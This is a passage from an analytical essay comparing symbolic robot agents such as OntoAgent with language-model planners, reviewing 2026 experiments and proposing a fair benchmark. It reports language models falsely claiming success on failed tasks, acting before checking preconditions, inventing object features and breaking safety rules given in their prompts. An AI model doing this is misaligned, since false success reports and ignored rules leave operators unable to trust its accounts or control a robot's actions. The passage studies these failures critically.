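A drafted entry is as easy to read as a handwritten one, and the agent uses it in the same way, so the record of the robot's reasoning is just as faithful. If the robot resets something it should have replaced, an investigator can trace the plan back to the CIRCUIT-BREAKER entry, whoever wrote it.

The reason for the entry is harder to find. Nirenburg and colleagues describe step by step how the system arrived at POWER-PANEL, but they call the steps a "rational reconstruction" and don't claim that Claude worked that way. Their account is therefore an explanation after the fact, which they criticise language models for giving. They plan to turn the steps into ordinary programs, which would solve the problem for the steps they manage to convert.

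Until then, the most useful thing to keep is the evidence for each piece of knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference* (2026) links each procedure it extracts to the manual or video it came from. In *OntoAct*'s example of a fictional factory, two documents say that a storage unit supplies a certain machine, so the system records both as support for that relation. Only one of them, a maintenance record, describes how workers restarted the machine by refilling the storage unit, so the general rule for diagnosing stopped machines has one source. A reader can see that the rule rests on a single repair without knowing how the model came to propose it.

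People still have to check the drafts, and that may be the weak point. Suppose a model drafts 25,000 entries and 5% are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the 1,250 errors, 250 remain. Handwritten entries contain errors too, such as the mismatch between the frame for SURGERY and its lexicon entry. But a person who writes an entry has to think about it, while a reviewer on the two-hundredth draft of the day can just click "accept". The apartment-price experiments don't make me optimistic that reviewers will be careful, since people who could see the formula were no better at rejecting an absurd price. Reviewers would probably do better if they wrote down the main facts about a word before seeing the draft, though this would use up some of the time saved.

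### The cost of correcting one error

Return to the missing coolant. A developer has several ways to correct such an omission, depending on the kind of agent:

| Correction | Work involved | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the ontology | minutes if the concepts exist, longer if they don't | every diagnosis that uses the entry |
| Add a line to a language model's prompt | minutes | wherever that prompt is in use, if the model follows it |
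| Add a document for the model to look up | minutes to hours | when the model finds the document and follows it |
| Train the model further | prepare examples, run the training, test again | possibly everywhere, including unrelated answers |

These are rough judgments, because nobody seems to have timed the same correction in each kind of system. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) mentions another option, trying to locate one piece of knowledge inside a model and change it. That comes closest to editing an entry, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

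A prompt is usually the easiest way to correct a single error, but the ontology works better when there are many corrections. A prompt with 500 special instructions takes a lot of compute to process, and some of them will probably conflict without anyone noticing. Looking up instructions as needed keeps the prompt short, but it didn't help in the HARMONIC comparison, where Claude Opus 4.6 usually found the right procedure but never followed it.

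The cost of correcting an agent depends as much on the number of errors as on the time each one takes to fix. In an invented example, filling 500 gaps in an ontology at 20 minutes each would take 167 hours, while correcting 50 errors in a language model at two hours each would take 100. The symbolic agent would take longer to correct overall, even though each repair would be six times faster. A shipping company could estimate the number of errors and the time per repair from a few months of trial repairs, and I think those estimates would be more useful to it than any general argument about which approach is cheaper.

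Switching to a language model doesn't remove the need to write procedures. Somebody had to prepare the English procedures for the HARMONIC comparison. Writing such instructions well may take about as much effort as writing scripts, since the hard part of both is working out what each step requires. Somebody will also have to revise the instructions when the ship gets a new cooling system.

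## Whether a symbolic core makes agents more reliable

Writing scripts is easier to justify if robots that follow them make fewer mistakes than robots run by language models. Oruganti and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with the ship repair job. They replaced OntoAgent with six language models, one at a time, and left the rest of the robot unchanged. The models did worse than OntoAgent on every measure, even when they could look up its procedures in English.

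The experiment is good evidence that language models from early 2026 often sent the robot to search before they knew what it was looking for. It is much weaker evidence that symbolic agents are more reliable in general, because it tested only one task, which the developers had built for OntoAgent, and used OntoAgent's own run as the standard.

### Six language models in OntoAgent's place

Oruganti and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three companies: Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. The tactical layer sent sensor data twice a second, and each delivery triggered a call to the model. The prompt contained the conversation so far, all earlier commands and their outcomes, the objects the robot had seen, and the robot's current state. The models had the same commands as OntoAgent,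 each with a description, and could search the ship's service log.

Each model did the job five times using only what it had learned in training and five times with an extra tool that returned English versions of OntoAgent's scripts, for a total of 60 trials. The written procedure for fetching requires the robot to know an object's identifying features and storage location before it makes a physical move. The models had to decide for themselves whether to look up the procedure.

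| Measure | OntoAgent | Models without procedures | Models with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature action | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the thermostat | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes before reading the log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Unsupported factual claims per trial | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose the correct command, SEARCH | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

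"Premature action" means the model sent a physical command before it had established the thermostat's features and location. All differences between the last two columns are statistically significant except for unsupported claims.

In 15 of the 60 trials, a model chose WAYPOINT, which meant it had to stop the robot itself, and it did not recover in any of these trials. Seven ended in loops. In four, the model reported success without having found a thermostat. In the other four, the robot stalled or the model lost track of its location.

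The same model could also behave differently between trials. On their project page, Oruganti and colleagues show one trial in which Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the job and another in which it sent the robot off without checking what the thermostat looks like.

Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the deficits are "architectural rather than knowledge-based". They reason that the procedures supplied the necessary knowledge, so the remaining failures must come from how the models reason. They think an agent needs a built-in mechanism that compares what a plan requires with the information the agent has, and that better prompts can't replace it. They also argue that nobody could certify a robot that only sometimes checks its preconditions, because nobody could predict when it would skip the check.

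### How OntoAgent's run shaped the measures

Oruganti and colleagues derived their measures from the steps OntoAgent takes in this scenario. OntoAgent suggests causes, reads the log, asks about the thermostat, and then uses SEARCH. A model scored well if it did the same, so the definition of the measures nearly guaranteed OntoAgent's perfect scores.

The measure for diagnosis is the most questionable. Without the procedures, the models started from the service log in 87% of trials, which counted against them. But the robot learned from the log that the thermostat was too old, so a mechanic who checked the log first would have found the answer sooner. There is a case for considering possible causes before reading the log, because a misleading entry might fix a mechanic's attention on the wrong part, but this log wasn't misleading. None of the measures recorded whether the diagnosis was correct.

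Premature action is a better measure, but it had surprisingly little effect on whether the robot finished the job. Without the procedures, the models acted prematurely in all 30 trials and still completed 14. With them, at least 13 trials were both premature and successful, since 18 were premature and 25 were successful out of 30. The choice of command mattered much more:

| Out of 30 trials | Without procedures | With procedures | Change |
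|---|---|---|---|
| Chose SEARCH | 17 | 28 | +11 |
| Completed the task | 14 | 25 | +11 |

The models mostly chose the right command once they had access to the procedures. By Oruganti and colleagues' own reasoning, the models failed without the procedures mainly because they lacked knowledge. OntoAgent itself relies on its script to choose the command.

Acting too early would matter more if the ship's stores held several similar thermostats, because a robot that had made up the features could bring Daniel the wrong one. A scenario with two thermostats that differ in one feature would test directly for this error.

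### What the statistics compare

The significance tests compare the models without procedures to the models with them. They don't compare either group to OntoAgent, whose column in the table is only a reference. A rough comparison is possible if we suppose that OntoAgent had also done the job 30 times and succeeded every time:

| Measure | OntoAgent (supposed) | Models with procedures | Fisher's exact test |
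|---|---|---|---|
| Premature action | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 | p < 0.001 |
| Completed the task | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | p = 0.052 |

On these figures, the models clearly skip checks that OntoAgent makes. There is only borderline evidence that they complete fewer jobs than OntoAgent when they have the procedures.

Even this calculation is generous, because it treats all 30 trials as independent. Each of six models did the same job five times, at a setting meant to remove randomness. Repeating a job shows how consistently a model does that job, but gives little evidence about other jobs.

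Counting models instead of trials makes the results look less certain. The reduction in premature action came mainly from three of the six models. If those three improved and the other three stayed the same, a sign test gives p = 0.25, whereas the published test gives p < 0.001. The procedures probably helped some models, but six models and one scenario are too few to show how widely that result applies.

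### Is the problem architectural?

Architecture doesn't easily explain the invented features. All six models are language models working through the same software, yet with the procedures available, two stopped inventing features altogether, while two others didn't improve at all. Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models, improved most on every measure. Gemini 3 Pro read the procedures and did not improve. Differences in training seem a more natural explanation.

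Oruganti and colleagues also conclude from this pattern that a buyer can't assume a larger model will be more reliable. The warning is fair whatever the cause.

GPT-5 Mini never looked up either procedure, so its trials don't test how a model performs with the same knowledge as OntoAgent. It improved anyway. Oruganti and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, but they also report that both conditions shared the same base prompt. Perhaps having a tool for retrieving plans was enough to make it plan more carefully. Putting the procedures directly into every prompt would distinguish failures to look up a procedure from failures to follow it. Claude Opus 4.6 would still have a problem, since it looked up procedures and then ignored them.

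The result for unsupported claims is also ambiguous. With the procedures, the share of trials in which models expressed uncertainty about their diagnosis rose from 43% to 93%, but the number of unsupported claims didn't fall. Oruganti and colleagues infer that the models were imitating caution without becoming more accurate. But they counted unsupported claims per trial, and at least one model suggested many more causes when it had the procedures, so the share of its claims that were unsupported may have fallen.

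Oruganti and colleagues predict that further training wouldn't fix the premature actions, because explicit instructions are a stronger intervention than training examples and the instructions had failed. This is doubtful, since developers already use training to instil similar habits, such as following instructions and using tools. The prediction also remains untested, because they didn't train any of the models to check preconditions.

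A simpler remedy would be a program between the model and the robot that rejects a SEARCH command until the model has the thermostat's features. The program would have to check where each feature came from, because the model could invent one. If the command specified a brass thermostat and neither Daniel nor any document had mentioned brass, the program would reject it and tell the model to ask.

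Oruganti and colleagues argue that additions like this rebuild, piece by piece, what a cognitive architecture already provides. They have a point, since the check is symbolic and somebody has to write the preconditions. But the program would be much smaller than OntoAgent, and the language model could still interpret Daniel's words and suggest causes. The experiment therefore supports symbolic checks on a robot's actions more than it supports giving a symbolic system control of all its reasoning.

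Oruganti and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one scenario with five trials for each combination of model and condition, that their yes-or-no measures hide partial competence, and that the procedures left out some of the ontology. Their measures match OntoAgent's steps, which they treat as a feature of the design. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since March, and nobody seems to have published a rerun. The percentages may already be out of date, though the tendency to act without checking could persist in newer models.

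### Language models that report success when they have failed

Other groups have also found that language models misjudge their own situation. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had four language models control a simulated one-armed robot in a two-room household. In the first task, the robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. In the second, it had to swap the mug and the cube, which meant finding a temporary place for one of them. The simulator checked whether the objects had ended up in the right places.

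| Model | Put objects away: runs | Success | Swap two objects: runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

The three models that sometimes failed reported success in some of their failed runs. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every run it failed, including about 75 on the swapping task. Some runs failed because the model treated the task as already finished and would not start it.

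These false beliefs could also carry over into later runs. The robot stored a report of each attempt, which the model itself labelled a success or failure, and could look up these reports later. Shaji and colleagues think mislabelled reports may explain why Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at swapping as its memory grew. They recommend an external check, such as a person or a separate model, on whether a task succeeded. For this task, a program that compares the positions of the mug and the cube with the goal would be enough.

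Claude succeeded in all 16 runs, which is encouraging, but so few runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%. Claude also took 30 to 150 seconds to respond to each request, which Shaji and colleagues consider impractical for a robot that has to react quickly. The versions of Qwen and DeepSeek tested were heavily compressed to run on local computers, which may have lowered their scores.

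The models often recovered from mistakes here, whereas no model in the HARMONIC comparison recovered from the wrong command. When the robot tried to put an object in an occupied space, the tool reported the failure and the reason, and the model usually changed its plan, but a robot that drives past a thermostat gets no such message. A model's apparent inability to recover may therefore depend partly on how clearly the robot's software reports errors.

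This study doesn't show how a symbolic agent would have performed. A conventional planning program would solve the swap almost instantly if somebody gave it a correct description of the room and the robot's actions. Shaji and colleagues suggest comparing their system with other cognitive architectures in future work.

### Flexible robots that ignore some of their rules

Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, tested OpenAI's o3 language model as the planner for Mobipick, a physical indoor robot with an arm. The model chose actions from a fixed list of skills such as "pick" and "navigate". It received symbolic facts such as on(object, table_1) rather than camera images, and other software derived those facts from what the robot perceived. The robot therefore combined a learned planner with a simple symbolic description of its surroundings.

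Their best result required planning ahead. Mobipick had to carry a box with a multimeter inside to table 2, and a safety rule prohibited it from placing anything on a surface it hadn't looked at. But it couldn't look at the table while holding the box, because turning the arm would tip the multimeter out. The model had the robot look at table 2 before fetching the box. Oruganti and colleagues found their models unreliable at this kind of reasoning about consequences.

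In other runs, the model ignored parts of its prompt. When asked for a tool to drive screws, it chose a screwdriver over a power drill because the screwdriver was lighter, although the prompt described the screwdriver as harder to grasp. The planned movement would have hit the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop. The model also sometimes put objects down without checking for free space, and it checked for unexpected events at irregular intervals despite repeated changes to the prompt. To compensate, the developers often repeated a safety rule in several parts of the prompt, but the model still occasionally broke such rules.

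The system was easy to transfer, however. In about one day, the team adapted it to Valdemar, an agricultural robot, and tested it in simulation. They mostly had to rewrite the prompt and connect the robot's existing skills. In one experiment, Valdemar's battery ran low during a tour of the garden. In repeated trials, the model sent Valdemar back to charge and then resumed the tour where it had left off. Because the instructions didn't specify a charging level, the robot charged to 80% in some runs and 90% or 100% in others.

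Lima and colleagues describe seven experiments but give no success rates, so readers can't tell how often the good or the bad behaviour occurs. The experiments do show why reliability on one prepared job is too narrow a standard. A robot that follows its script perfectly may need a lot of new knowledge before it can do anything in a garden.

### Rules and learned models on the same household tasks

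*Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026) is the most useful comparison from outside the OntoAgent group because its symbolic, learned and combined agents all did the same tasks. An AI agent helped a simulated person with jobs such as making breakfast and setting up a workstation. The two could see what was happening in the house but couldn't talk to each other.

A system called KAT plans with logical rules, such as one that an agent can't take an object out of a closed appliance. Small decision trees, initially trained on 1,000 examples, predict what the person will do next with 85% accuracy. GPT-4o mini predicts which task will come after the current one, so that the agent can prepare for both. For example, while fetching eggs for breakfast, the agent might also take out something for lunch.

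The researchers compared versions of the system on 100 daily routines. KAT averaged 26.8 steps per routine. The table shows the other versions relative to KAT, and lower numbers are better.

| Version | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| KAT | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Without predictions of the person's actions | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Without guesses about the next task | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Rules only | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini chooses every action | 1.5 | 1.5 |

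The rules alone did only slightly better than the language model alone. Most of KAT's advantage came from adding learned predictions to the rule-based planner. Without those predictions, the agent often reached for the same food as the person. This fits Oruganti and colleagues' view that a symbolic planner should keep control, but it also suggests that such a planner needs a lot of help from learned components to work well with people.

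Symbolic checking also improved GPT-4o mini's predictions of coming tasks. A validator that removed and reordered tasks using knowledge of the household raised their precision from 0.78 to 0.99. A simple statistical model based on past routines reached 0.75 without a language model, so the validator contributed much more to precision than GPT-4o mini's general knowledge did.

When GPT-4o mini chose every action, it sometimes broke rules in its prompt. For example, it tried to go straight to a desk that wasn't adjacent, despite a rule marked as critical that it move only to adjacent locations. The researchers corrected up to three such errors per trial, so its score would have been worse without their help. But GPT-4o mini was a small model even when OpenAI released it in 2024, and a current model would probably do much better.

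The simulated person was a logical program with some randomness added, which may have made it easier to predict than a real person. The table also measures efficiency rather than safety. An agent that takes 40 steps instead of 27 is slower, but it hasn't necessarily done anything dangerous.

In another experiment, Dodampegama and Sridharan removed 40–45% of one symbolic agent's knowledge. The agent often couldn't compute a valid plan, so its teammates had to do its share. After it had learned some of the missing rules from descriptions and its own observations, the team needed 24% fewer steps. The HARMONIC comparison could not reveal this kind of failure because OntoAgent had the knowledge the job required.

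### A fair test

An agent's developers shouldn't choose the tasks used to judge its reliability. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by AI agents, lists the wider problem of fair benchmarking among its four directions for future research. *Narrow and Deep* offers a partial precedent. Its researchers registered their evaluation plan in advance and tested four open-weight models on reading and diagnosis tasks taken from a real plant's records.

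For the ship robot, an independent team could write 75 maintenance tasks and keep them secret. It would then give the developers of each agent the ship's manuals, the same list of robot commands and 200 hours to prepare. The OntoAgent group could spend the time on scripts and lexicon entries, with a language model drafting some of them. A second group, experienced with language-model agents, could spend it on prompts, tools and practice runs, whereas in the March experiment OntoAgent's developers also prepared its competitors. A third group would build a language-model agent whose commands have to pass a symbolic check. No group could change its agent after the 200 hours.

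The tasks should include situations that reward different abilities:

- Daniel leaves out a detail, and the agent has to ask for it.
- Daniel has given every detail, so any question wastes his time.
- An entry in the service log points to the wrong part.
- The part isn't in the stores, and the robot has to report that.
- Daniel uses a word that appears in none of the manuals.

The judges would score outcomes without knowing which agent produced them. They would record whether the robot brought the right part, whether it damaged anything, how many needless questions it asked and whether it falsely reported success. An agent could read the log first or last without affecting its score, as long as it got the diagnosis right.

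With 75 tasks for each agent, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 95%. Giving every agent the same tasks could make the test more sensitive. The team should repeat some tasks to measure consistency but shouldn't count the repetitions as extra tasks.

Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures*, propose measures that address the trade-off between systems people can verify and systems that cope with noisy input and a wide range of language. A single success rate could hide that trade-off. Suppose the test produced these results, scaled to 100 tasks (the numbers are invented):

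| Outcome | Symbolic agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 60 | 88 |
| Stops and asks a person to take over | 38 | 4 |
| Fails without telling anyone | 2 | 8 |

The language-model agent completes far more tasks but has four times as many unnoticed failures. If each takeover takes a person ten minutes, the symbolic agent's 34 extra requests add up to 340 minutes. It avoids six unnoticed failures, so it is the better choice only if each of those would waste more than about 57 minutes. A wrongly repaired engine would probably waste much more time than that, while bringing Daniel the wrong spanner would waste a few minutes.
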